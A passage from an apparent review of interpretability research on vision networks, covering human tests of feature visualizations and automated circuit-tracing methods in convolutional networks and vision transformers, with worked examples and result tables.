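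The test with two photographs has another weakness, which some of Borowski's participants had described. If one photograph clearly resembles the weak references, participants can choose the other without knowing what excites the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th of 50,000, which contain almost no information about what excites it.

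Participants should then have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, over 1,840. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 had looked slightly easier to interpret, at 83% against 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, with the ResNet-50 at about 23 points and the transformer at about 26. The gap is small either way, so the reversal is mainly a reason to be cautious about small differences between any networks. The subtraction also assumes that people use elimination just as often when the strong references are informative, which is unlikely.

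However, elimination doesn't explain why photographs did better than synthetic images, because photographs also did better in the conditions of Borowski and colleagues' second experiment that had no weak references. Elimination does affect the automated score, because the score's formula raises it when a photograph is unlike the weak references.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between given answers with two tasks in which participants can't succeed by eliminating a wrong one. Participants either click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active, or describe the feature in their own words. Both tasks show a feature visualization together with nine photographs and heatmaps of the active regions, so the experiment can't measure how much each contributed.

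### What is left of the case for synthetic images

Feature visualization has improved since the first of these experiments. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that the images Olah's method produces for a vision transformer have far more fine detail than photographs. Its method, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency in the image at its average in ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases.

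They tested MACO on three networks with the covered-square task. MACO images helped people with the deeper networks, while images made by Olah's method did not. So part of the poor record of synthetic images comes from Olah's method, which suits older networks best. But the test did not include photographs as references, so it is unclear whether MACO images would match them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same study, notes that the units came from the output layer, where they are easier to recognise than in the middle layers, where researchers most need help.

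The evidence suggests that photographs are better references than feature visualizations for predicting which other photographs will excite a unit. They did better in both of Borowski's experiments and in every network of the 2023 study that allowed a comparison, and they take almost no effort to find. Feature visualizations were better than no references when the photographs in the question were extreme, but nearly useless when the photographs were slightly less extreme. A description of a unit based only on a feature visualization is therefore likely to be wrong about much of the unit's ordinary behaviour.

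The experiments provide less evidence about other uses of synthetic images. None of them tested drawings of known shape, such as the curves that Olah's group used. With those drawings, researchers can measure the unit's response directly and don't have to guess what a strange picture means.

A better test of whether feature visualizations show causes would use images that separate features which usually appear together. For example, participants could predict whether a unit responds more to images with wheels but no road or to images with road but no wheels. Reference photographs of cars on roads would help them little, but a feature visualization that isolates the cause should help a lot. The covered-square test comes closest to this, but its patches were large and it used only photographs near the top of each unit's activation range.

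## Tracing circuits across the layers of convolutional networks

Photographs help people predict a unit's responses, but they don't by themselves show which earlier units produce those responses. Olah's group worked that out for a few units by reading weights, which took months. Several groups have since tried to trace the connections mostly automatically, using photographs.

### Joining units by their labels

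In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu built on network dissection by linking Broden's object labels to WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of other things. Pixels labelled "dog" or "cat" then also count as "animal", which raised the number of object concepts from 672 to 1,177. They labelled units in the last layers of AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet, all trained on Places365. They assigned two units to the same circuit if the units were in different layers and their labels were close in meaning according to WordNet.

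In AlexNet this gave a circuit of 27 units for clothing, garments, trousers, sweaters, shirts and jerseys. Massidda and Bacciu set all 27 to zero and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses. It fell by 8 percentage points for clothing stores, 6 for gift shops and 5 for dressing rooms, and changed little for most other classes. Removing only the units for jerseys, the circuit's most common label, lowered accuracy by 5 points for both clothing stores and gift shops, and the five classes with the largest drops included hardware stores and castles. The larger effect of removing the whole circuit is unsurprising, since it contains more units. The concentration of its effect on places with clothes in them is better evidence that the units belong together.

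These links, though, come from a dictionary, WordNet, and not from the network, so they provide little evidence of how units are connected. Two clothing units in successive layers may have no strong connection. WordNet would probably separate wheel units from car units, because a wheel is not a kind of car, but Olah's group found that the wheel unit feeds the car unit.

Massidda and Bacciu tested influence between layers in a second version of the method, which used learned mixtures of units. At image locations showing the later concept, they measured the fraction of cases in which a small increase in the earlier mixture raised the later one. They subtracted a half from this fraction, so that a mixture with no consistent influence scores zero. In an animal circuit in ResNet-18, the pairs they list scored between 0.06 and 0.37, while circuits with randomised concepts averaged zero. Concepts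 therefore tend to strengthen related concepts in the next layer, but the method still needs labels to decide which pairs to test.

### Cross-layer attribution

Rajaram and colleagues, who include Antonio Torralba, a co-author of network dissection, and Jacob Andreas, removed the labels. Their method, cross-layer attribution, needs only a few dozen pictures of a concept. For unit $m$ in one layer and unit $n$ in the next, it computes

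$$s_{m,n} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} |a_m(x)| \cdot \frac{\partial \lVert A_n(x)\rVert_2}{\partial a_m(x)}$$

Here $X$ is the set of pictures, $a_m(x)$ is the earlier unit's activation on picture $x$, and $\lVert A_n(x)\rVert_2$ is the size of the later unit's activation map (the square root of the sum of its squared values). The derivative is the rate at which that size grows as the earlier unit's activation rises. A unit scores zero if it is inactive on the pictures or has no effect on the next layer.

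Suppose a wheel unit has an activation of 3 on one car photograph and 1 on another, and the car unit's response grows by 2 for each unit of increase. The products are 6 and 2, so the average score is 4. Suppose the same calculation for three earlier units and three later ones gives these scores:

| Earlier unit | Car | Bus | Road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Wheel | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
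| Window | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

If the circuit may have two units per layer ($k = 2$), the program finds it as follows.

1. It makes a first guess at the earlier layer by taking the highest totals, which belong to edge and wheel.
2. It adds up the scores from those two units to each later unit. Car gets 6, bus 4 and road 3, so it keeps car and bus.
3. It sweeps backwards and ranks the earlier units again, counting only their influence on car and bus. Wheel gets 6, window 5 and edge 4, so window replaces edge.
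4. It sweeps forwards from wheel and window. Car gets 7, bus 4 and road 0, so the later layer stays the same.
5. It repeats the sweeps until nothing changes, which here takes one more round.

The edge unit drops out because much of its influence goes to the road unit, which is not in the circuit. With more layers, the sweeps run through all of them in the same way.

Rajaram and colleagues name the need to set each layer's size in advance as the method's main limitation. A concept that needs two units in one layer and thirty in the next will get too many or too few in one of them. To check whether the choice of $k$ changes which units the method picks first, they rebuilt circuits from scratch at steadily increasing sizes. The overlap (IoU) between one size and the next never fell below 0.85. A circuit of 50 units per layer that lies entirely inside one of 55 would score 50/55, or 0.91, so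 0.85 is close to the maximum.

### The car circuit from 100 photographs

Rajaram and colleagues first tested whether the method would find the circuit that Olah's group had found by hand. They took 25 photographs from each of four ImageNet classes (cab, minivan, pickup and sports car) and used the method to find five units in each of three layers of InceptionV1. The 15 units included all four from the hand-found circuit (car unit 447 and its three inputs). The other 11, spread over all three layers, also respond to cars.

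Each of these layers has about 500 units, so this can't be a coincidence. It is also a fairly independent confirmation, since Olah's group used feature visualizations and weights, and cross-layer attribution uses neither. But the researchers already knew which layers to look in.

To test whether the network uses the circuit, they replaced the activations along its paths with those from a photograph of a banana and measured how much the network's output changed on sports cars. The change was larger than for circuits picked by weight size, by influence on the car classes, or at random. Sports cars were one of the four classes that supplied the original photographs, so the comparison slightly favours their method over weight size and random choice, which used no photographs.

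The traced circuit also contains less detail than the hand-made one. It gives one number for each pair of units, so it doesn't show that the windows belong above the wheels. The program found the right units using photographs of ordinary cars, but someone would still have to read the weights to learn how the parts must be arranged.

### Composite pictures with known parts

Nobody knows all the circuits in an ordinary classifier, so there is no complete list to check a tracing method against. Rajaram and colleagues built a test case where the parts are known, a dataset called CatFish. Each of its 20 classes is a pair drawn from ten ImageNet classes, such as tabby and pajama or sports car and loafer. Every picture shows one photograph from each class in the pair, shrunk to 100 by 100 pixels and placed without overlap on a plain background of 300 by 300 pixels. They retrained InceptionV1 on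 60,000 of these pictures. The network can solve the task by recognising the two objects separately, so it should contain a tabby circuit that it uses for every pair that includes a tabby.

To find that circuit, they ran the method on the last three layers, using 25 pictures with a tabby in both halves. To ablate it, they set its units in the first of these layers to zero and computed the second layer, then restored every unit there outside the circuit to its original value. Only the circuit's own units in the second layer therefore changed. This is more precise than ordinary ablation, which changes everything downstream.

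Cutting the traced units did much more damage to the classes that contain the concept than cutting the units most active on the example pictures. Cutting random units or those with the largest weights had almost no effect.

The most active units overlapped little with the traced ones, so many units respond strongly to a tabby without contributing much to the answer.

Olah's group started from a unit they had already identified and followed the largest weights leading into it, rather than taking the largest weights in the whole layer. It is unsurprising that ranking a whole layer by weight size fails to distinguish tabbies from pajamas, because the weights are the same for every picture.

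Cutting the circuit for one concept in a two-concept class also removed that concept and left the other. When Rajaram and colleagues cut the sports-car circuit and showed pictures of a sports car with a loafer, the network was about equally likely to choose any of the classes that include a loafer. Accuracy on classes without the removed concept rose slightly because the network stopped mistakenly choosing classes that include it. The circuits for whole classes consisted largely of the circuits for their two concepts. For example, the circuits for tabby with pajama and tabby with joystick shared five units, all of which respond to tabbies.

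CatFish images combine real photographs in a way the researchers chose, and the concepts in them never overlap or share a background. Concepts in ordinary photographs are rarely this separate, and training on them does not particularly encourage a network to represent a tabby separately from the sofa it lies on.

### Written words on traffic lights

The last test addresses a practical problem with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. CLIP can mistake an apple for an iPod if someone tapes a paper with the word "iPod" to it. Rajaram and colleagues had CLIP classify traffic lights as red or green when text on the picture named the opposite colour. It was right 3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so it was almost always following the text.

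To find the units that process text, they wrote "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" in varying sizes, colours and positions over ImageNet photographs and traced the circuit from 50 of these images. They then set all the units in that circuit to zero and held every other unit at its original value. Accuracy on the misleading pictures rose from 3% to 87%, although this removed only 6% of the connections in one of CLIP's layers. The group that built MILAN had earlier tried a defence that removed every unit that seemed to recognise text.

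This is the most convincing intervention in the paper, because the researchers found the circuit using photographs that contained no traffic lights, yet intervening on it changed the answers about real ones. However, they tried three layers and many circuit sizes, so 87% may be the result from the best setting and may slightly overstate how well the intervention works. The figure also covers only traffic lights, and a network that can no longer read may do worse at recognising shop fronts or book covers.

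### Several circuits for one photograph

Cross-layer attribution returns one circuit for a set of pictures. Kwon and colleagues wanted to separate the different things in a single photograph. Their method, Granular Concept Circuits, starts with every unit whose response to the photograph is in the top 1% of its responses across the dataset. It traces a separate circuit forwards from each of these units, and connects a unit to one in the next layer only if the pair passes two tests.

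The first test silences the earlier unit $m$ and measures how far each later unit $n$ falls:

$$S_{NS}(m,n) = \frac{\max(0,\ a_n - a_n^{-m})}{\sum_{n'} \max(0,\ a_{n'} - a_{n'}^{-m})}$$

Here $a_n$ is the later unit's normal activation and $a_n^{-m}$ is its activation with unit $m$ silent. Suppose silencing a unit changes the activations of three later units from 5 to 2, from 4 to 3 and from 1 to 3. The first two fall by 3 and 1, and the third unit's rise counts as zero, so the sensitivity scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A statistical rule for detecting outliers sets the cut-off.

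Silencing a unit and using its gradient can give different estimates of its effect on a later unit. Suppose a later unit receives 5 from unit $m$ and −4 from the others, so its activation is 1. Activation times gradient gives unit $m$ a score of 5. Silencing unit $m$ lowers the later unit's total to −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so its activation falls by only 1.

The other test compares the meanings of two connected units. Kwon and colleagues list the images that most excite each unit and calculate the share of the earlier unit's images that are also on the later unit's list. If 20 of 50 images are on both lists, the score is 0.4. They keep a connection only if it scores above the layer's average. This is meant to remove connections between units that influence each other but have nothing recognisable in common, which makes the circuits easier to read but less complete. For instance, a wheel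 unit may respond most to bicycles and so share few top images with the car unit it feeds.

The method found 17 circuits in a ResNet-50 for a photograph of a scoreboard, including separate circuits for the sky behind it, flags and a clock. It found 11 for a photograph of a window screen. The method can also find circuits that different photographs share, such as a wheel circuit that responds to tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

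To test whether the circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues took 100 random ImageNet photographs, silenced all the units in each photograph's circuits and recorded the average class score before conversion to a probability.

| Network | Nothing silenced | Circuits silenced | Random units silenced | Units outside the circuits silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
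| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The number of silenced units is the same in the last three columns. Silencing the circuits causes an average fall of 8.6, compared with 2.4 for random units and less than 2 for units outside the circuits.

The differences are large, but the comparison favours the circuits. Each circuit starts from a unit that is unusually active on the photograph, and zeroing such units is disruptive whether or not they form a circuit. The units most active on the photograph would have been a better control, as in the CatFish experiment. The test also doesn't measure faithfulness, because the network is never run with only the circuits intact.

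Kwon and colleagues compared their method with cross-layer attribution in the last block of ResNet-50, removing connections from the most to the least important and then adding them back in the same order. Cross-layer attribution gave slightly steeper curves, so it ranked the most important connections a little better. Granular circuits are therefore useful for separating the parts of what drives the answer, but they are not the better choice for finding what drives it as a whole.

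That separation can help explain errors. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. The score for the correct class rose when the researchers silenced a circuit whose top images resembled typical pictures of soccer balls, and also when they doubled the activations of a circuit related to the dog.

In a study, 33 people rated the circuits an average of 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the photograph and 4.0 for covering its different concepts. More than 90% found the connections appropriate. But they judged the circuits by example images for each unit, and the method had already required connected units to have top images in common, so the connections would have looked sensible even if the network made little use of them.

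### Cutting away everything one unit doesn't need

Hamblin and colleagues removed as many of the connections leading to a target unit as they could while preserving its responses. Each connection is a kernel, the small grid of weights between two units. They scored each kernel by multiplying its output by the target unit's sensitivity to that output, ignoring the sign, then averaging over positions and summing over the photographs.

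The number of connections a unit needs varies widely. Some units' responses still correlate well with the originals when the circuit keeps only 0.1% of the connections, while others deteriorate quickly as connections are removed. One unit in AlexNet's third layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it, directly or through earlier layers. Hamblin and colleagues closely reproduced its responses with 13 kernels, few enough to draw the whole circuit from the pixels up. The unit's feature visualization looked complicated, but its strongest connections detected a magenta dot right of centre.

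Hamblin and colleagues also used the method to examine polysemantic units. A unit that responds to two unlike things may perform two separate computations, or it may detect something the two have in common that people overlook. One AlexNet unit responded to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers built one circuit to preserve its responses to the terriers and another for the cylinders. Each circuit lost its response to the other kind of image well before it lost the response it was built to preserve. The circuits used the same connections in the first layer and increasingly different ones after it. As a control, the researchers mixed the two kinds of image, split them at random and built a circuit for each half. These two circuits were nearly the same. The unit therefore performs two separate computations, which neither the top images alone nor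 a formula such as "terrier OR cylinder" could have shown.

For a unit that responds to circles, they drew synthetic images of quarter-circle arcs at different sizes and angles, then traced a circuit from a single arc. The circuit still responded to arcs of every size at that angle, but lost the response to other angles. The circuits for two different angles shared less than a tenth of their connections. Photographs of clocks and plates could not have shown this because they contain all the angles at once.

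### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used similar reasoning to split polysemantic units automatically. For each of the 100 photographs that activate a unit most strongly, they multiply every activation in the previous layer by the unit's sensitivity to it, much as cross-layer attribution does. The resulting list of numbers describes the route by which that photograph activated the unit. A clustering program sorts the lists into two groups, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit. A new photograph is assigned to the group with the most similar route.

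In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 units looked polysemantic. One responded to dogs' faces and to horizontal lines of text, another to lipstick and wild boar. Dreyer and colleagues sorted the photographs that activated each of these units into groups, according to the route through earlier layers that produced the activation. To score the groups, they cropped each photograph to the part that activated the unit and used CLIP to judge whether crops in the same group looked alike. Sorting by route did better than sorting by the layer's activations, probably because those activations reflect everything in the photograph, including things that don't affect the unit.

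The researchers have to choose the number of groups, and some units seemed to have three meanings. CLIP is also an imperfect way to judge the splits. One unit appeared to respond to triangular shapes, both in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP separates windmills from dogs, so a method would score well for splitting this unit even if the unit detects only triangular shapes. Hamblin and colleagues' comparison of circuits is a better test of whether a split is real, but it takes more work per unit.

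### Concepts as the parts of a circuit

Most of these methods build circuits from single units, though many concepts are spread over several units. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, replaced units with directions in a layer's activations. They start from 50 photographs of one class and work in three steps.

1. They cut each photograph into regions that the network represents similarly, beginning at the last layer and subdividing the regions at each earlier one.
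2. In each layer they cluster the regions from all the photographs, and each cluster becomes a concept.
3. They connect concepts in different layers. The weight of a connection is the share of the later concept's regions for which a small push towards the earlier concept moves the network's activations closer to the centre of the later one.

For tow trucks in VGG-16, one concept halfway through the network was a wheel on a road, and it received input from concepts for wheels and asphalt in the previous layer. The network represents wheels and road separately before combining them, although the two usually appear together in photographs.

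The number of concepts peaked at about 20, roughly a third of the way through the networks, and fell to about two in the last layer, which were usually the object and its background. The exact numbers depend on the clustering settings, but the same pattern appeared in three quite different networks. Suppressing a discovered concept in each of several layers reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions.

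Kowal and colleagues also traced an error in which a ResNet-50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The network's representations of the wheels and handlebars matched its tricycle concepts, but from the second of four layers onwards, those of the folding hood and the background matched its rickshaw concepts. Unlike a circuit of units, a map of directions doesn't show which parts of the network to switch off. It is also slow to produce, taking about 36 hours to cover every layer.

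### Connections that suppress

Cross-layer attribution keeps only the connections with the highest scores, and Granular Concept Circuits counts any negative influence as zero, so both leave out inhibitory connections. These connections matter in the circuits that Olah's group read from weights, where units for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads inhibit each other. Hamblin and colleagues keep them because they ignore the sign of a score. In their circle unit, they found separate circuits that lower the response to corners, which may be how the unit distinguishes circles from squares.

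A method that counts suppression can still miss it if excitation cancels it out. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) score whole paths from input to output, and object to scoring pairs of units and assembling a circuit from the scores afterwards. A path's contribution is the product of the sensitivities along it, accumulated as the image changes gradually from a blank one to the real one. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the change in the output.

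In a small network that reads handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues examined a unit that was active on images of 3 but added almost nothing to the score for 3. The unit influenced the output through 16,384 paths, many of them strong, but the positive and negative ones almost cancelled out. Measuring the unit's net score or ablating it would not reveal these strong paths. Because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, they developed a search that finds the strongest ones without listing them all. They have tried it on the digit network, a vision transformer and a model of the mouse retina. Nobody seems to have applied it to the car circuit yet.

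Members of the same Stanford group measured suppression in a larger network, ResNet-50. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each unit raised or lowered the score of the network's top answer for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In early layers, units that raised the score a lot also lowered it a lot. In later layers this relationship was weaker. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions, instead of on activations, to find groups of units that act together. Removing about 2% of the units in a layer, chosen from the groups most closely associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. Across classes, using these groups required removing fewer units than using groups found from activations, so contributions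 were a better guide than activations, as in CatFish.

Żukowska and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Seeing Through Circuits*. They argue that circuits of this kind identify the important units without explicitly modelling the connections between them. This applies to cross-layer attribution, which selects units and treats the links as a by-product, but much less to Hamblin and colleagues' method, which removes the connections themselves.

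## Tracing circuits in vision transformers

In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights links each pair of units in neighbouring layers, and these weights are the same for every photograph. Vision transformers have no such grids, so researchers had to trace their circuits in other ways.

A typical vision transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers. It adds one more list, the class token, which corresponds to no patch. Most classifiers of this kind compute their answer from that token. Each layer then adds to these lists instead of replacing them:

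$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_{h} a_h^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream, the running total that enters layer $\ell$. The term $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each patch separately. Each $a_h^{(\ell)}$ is the output of an attention head, which copies information between patches. A head recalculates for every photograph how much each patch should take from each of the others. A wheel patch may therefore influence a car-door patch in one photograph but not in another, so the route cannot be read from any fixed set of weights.

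Single units are also harder to interpret in transformers. In the examples that *VisionLogic* (2025) compares, a transformer used more units per visual concept than a ResNet. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that units in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic.

### Naming 6,600 features

Jinyeong Kim, Junhyeok Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University therefore built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), they trained autoencoders on the residual stream throughout three transformers: a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP and DINOv2. They accepted only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations.

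The researchers first checked whether people could interpret the features. For each layer, they mixed 640 displays, some for features and some for original units, and rated each as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen people with no background in the field did the same. Both groups rated features significantly higher than units in every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

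The displays showed whole photographs along with the patches that activated a feature most strongly. Showing the patches matters in early layers, where a feature may be active on a single patch and the rest of the photograph is irrelevant. But raters still saw only strong responses, as in the earlier checks of unit labels.

Kim and colleagues then labelled 200 features at each of 11 depths in each network, 6,600 in all, and cross-checked one another's labels. As in convolutional networks, colour and line features dominated the early layers, and object features dominated the late ones. The patch grid affects what the early features can detect. One early feature responded to L-shaped corners only when the corner fell inside a single patch. A feature five layers later responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

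Labelling by hand is slow, and the results depend on who does it. *Inside the Visual Mind* (2026) automates the labelling with 64,000 probe images and a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts. Like network dissection, it uses a fixed list of concepts, but a much longer one.

### Curves and positions

Some of the labelled features were curve detectors like those in InceptionV1. Kim and colleagues tested them with synthetic images that had a curve drawn inside every patch, varying the curve's angle and curvature. Each curve feature in the transformer's second layer responded to curves near one angle, and together the features covered the full circle. Because each curve fitted inside a patch, the test doesn't show how these features respond to longer curves that cross several patches.

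Other features responded to a place in the picture, whatever was there. To find them, Kim and colleagues calculated how much a feature's activity reveals about position:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

$T$ is the number of patches, $f_p$ is how often the feature is active at patch $p$, and $f$ is how often it is active overall. A feature that is equally active at every patch scores 0, while one that is active 40% of the time on the left half of the image and 10% on the right scores about 0.06, just above the cut-off of 0.05.

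Early position features covered single patches, rows or columns, while later ones covered broader areas. Together they covered the whole grid. Photographs could bias this measure, because sky is usually at the top, so a sky feature would also be more active there. Kim and colleagues report that position features were clearly separate from the rest, so the exact cut-off mattered little.

These features are easy to miss when looking at the photographs that activate them most, since the photographs for a top-left-corner feature will have nothing visible in common. Broden has no label for them either.

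### Working backwards from the answer

To connect the features, Kim and colleagues treat each feature as a node and average its activation over all patches. One extra node per layer, the error node, holds whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. For a feature $u$ and a feature $d$ in the next layer, the importance of the connection is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u - u')$$

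where $m$ is the score for the class in question minus the average score over all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a feature for roundness has an activation of 3 on a photograph of an apple and a median of 1. If the next layer's fruit feature rises by 0.5 for each unit of roundness, and the apple score rises by 2 for each unit of fruit, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 2.

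The program builds the circuit backwards, starting with the $k$ most important features in the last layer. It then ranks the features one layer earlier by the total importance of their connections to the features it has kept, and repeats this down to the first layer. Earlier methods for language models ranked features by their connections to everything in the next layer. They would rank a feature with an importance of 5 through unselected features and 1 through selected ones above a feature with an importance of 3 through selected ones only, although the second contributes more to the circuit.

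Two problems are specific to images. The first is the number of patches, since 196 patches make more than 38,000 pairs for every pair of features. Kim and colleagues need only the total over those pairs, which they get by weighting the later activations by their effect on $m$, summing them and differentiating the sum once. This is about 200 times faster and takes a few seconds per photograph.

The second is that gradients in vision transformers are noisy, partly because of steps that rescale values. For example, if a step divides a value of 4 by its own size, the output is 1. A small change in the value doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and the value seems to contribute nothing. Holding the divisor fixed at 4 gives a gradient of 1/4 and a contribution of 4 × 1/4 = 1, the whole output. Kim and colleagues used LibraGrad, an existing correction that removes or rescales the misleading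 parts of the gradient, and extended it to the autoencoders.

### How much behaviour the circuits keep

They measured faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(G)$ is the score from the full network, $m(C)$ is the score when only the circuit works, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when nothing does. If these are 12, 10 and 2, the faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%. The table gives percentages for 1,500 photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

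| Nodes | How they were chosen | ImageNet classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | at random | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Units | backwards, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Features | at random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features | cross-layer attribution | 56.3 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| Features | backwards, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features | backwards, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

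The gap between units and features is largest for CLIP, where the best unit circuits barely beat random ones. Sparsity may explain part of the gap. Nearly every unit is nonzero on any patch, but only a few features are active, so a small share of the features can include most of the active ones.

Each of these figures is the area under a curve over 11 circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, so 94.1% does not apply to the circuits with three features per layer that Kim and colleagues drew for people to read.

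The comparison is also a little unfair to cross-layer attribution, which Rajaram and colleagues designed to find units that influence one another, not to account for the class score. Kim and colleagues had to write their own version of the method because no code was available.

Completeness applies the same formula to the network without the circuit, $f(G \setminus C)$, with the circuit's features held at their medians. A low value means the network depends on the circuit. Kim and colleagues report 1 minus completeness, so that higher is better, and their circuits scored 99.6%, 99.8% and 99.7% on the three networks. Random sets of features scored 78% to 90%, so this test separates good circuits from bad ones much less sharply than faithfulness does.

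Both measures use only the final answer. To test the links inside the circuit, Kim and colleagues switched off its features in one layer and measured the average fall in the activations of its features in later layers, which they call causality. It was 54% to 55%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. Cross-layer attribution did as well or slightly better, at 55% to 57%, as its design would suggest.

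### An apple, a curve and some graffiti

The circuit drawn for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple has features for green in layers 0 to 5, for round shapes from layer 6 and for round fruit in layer 8. In layer 9 a feature appears that responds only to Granny Smiths. Error nodes contribute substantially at two points, so part of the circuit remains undescribed.

The method can also explain a feature instead of a class if $m$ is replaced with the feature's activation. In the circuit for one feature that responds to the upper halves of curves, colour contrasts combine into lines, which combine into simpler curves. InceptionV1 builds its curve units in much the same order.

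Kim and colleagues also looked for cues that the classifier shouldn't rely on. In ImageNet, freight cars often carry graffiti, so a classifier may treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. The team traced a circuit from one photograph for each of seven classes in which earlier research had found this problem. The freight car circuit had inputs for graffiti, containers and wheels. The hummingbird circuit included a component for bird feeders, and the koala circuit included one for eucalyptus.

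They then switched off the one misleading feature in each class. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 84.8% against 84.9%. They also tested how well the class score separated photographs of the real thing from photographs with only the misleading cue, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training photographs of each class, reached 0.917. Using one photograph per class therefore gave about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement, though a person had to recognise the misleading feature, and these classes were already known to have one.

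### Reading weights again

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, found the graffiti and the bird feeder without being told where to look. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what the MLPs do. Each feature reads the input of one MLP and helps to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. After training, the weight between two features is fixed:

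$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{dec}^{s,l},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum includes everything that feature $s$ writes into the layers between the two features, and the angle brackets measure how well this matches what feature $t$ responds to. This allows researchers to read weights much as Olah's group did, but the weights alone turned out to be a poor guide because many pairs of features have a large weight and are almost never active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by how often photographs activate both features.

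They tested this on 50 ImageNet classes by setting the ten highest-ranked features for each class to their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Ranking by weight alone lowered it only to 48%, and ranking by joint activity alone to 50%. The same pattern held for the other two networks, though the drop was much smaller for DINO (from 76% to 62%).

To find misleading cues, they looked for features that have a strong weight to the class but are seldom active on varied photographs of it. They did not need to know the cue in advance, but a person still has to look at the feature to see that the cue is graffiti.

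Transcoders replace a vision transformer's MLPs more accurately for the class token than for the image patches. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of a CLIP model and left its attention unchanged. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the original model's accuracy was 80.4%. Accuracy was 80.9% with every MLP replaced for the class token only, but 68.9% with every MLP replaced for the patches as well. Errors made on patches in early layers seem to build up, which is a problem for circuits that start from colours and edges.

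### Choosing connections

The methods of Chen and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues capture attention only indirectly. Kim and colleagues' gradients pass through the attention heads but don't show what each head did. In Vi-CD, a method that Żukowska and colleagues published in April 2026, the nodes are whole attention heads and whole MLPs, and a circuit is a set of connections between them. A connection from $u$ to $v$ represents the part of $v$'s input that $u$ added to the residual stream.

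To limit the number of connections, Żukowska and colleagues treat all the heads in a layer as sharing one input. In a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves about 2,000 connections instead of more than 11,000.

They test each connection with activation patching, which runs the network on two versions of an image and mixes the results. One version is an ordinary photograph, of a zebra for example. In the other, a program has cut out the zebra and filled the hole with plausible background. Each component $v$ then receives

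$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x})\big)$$

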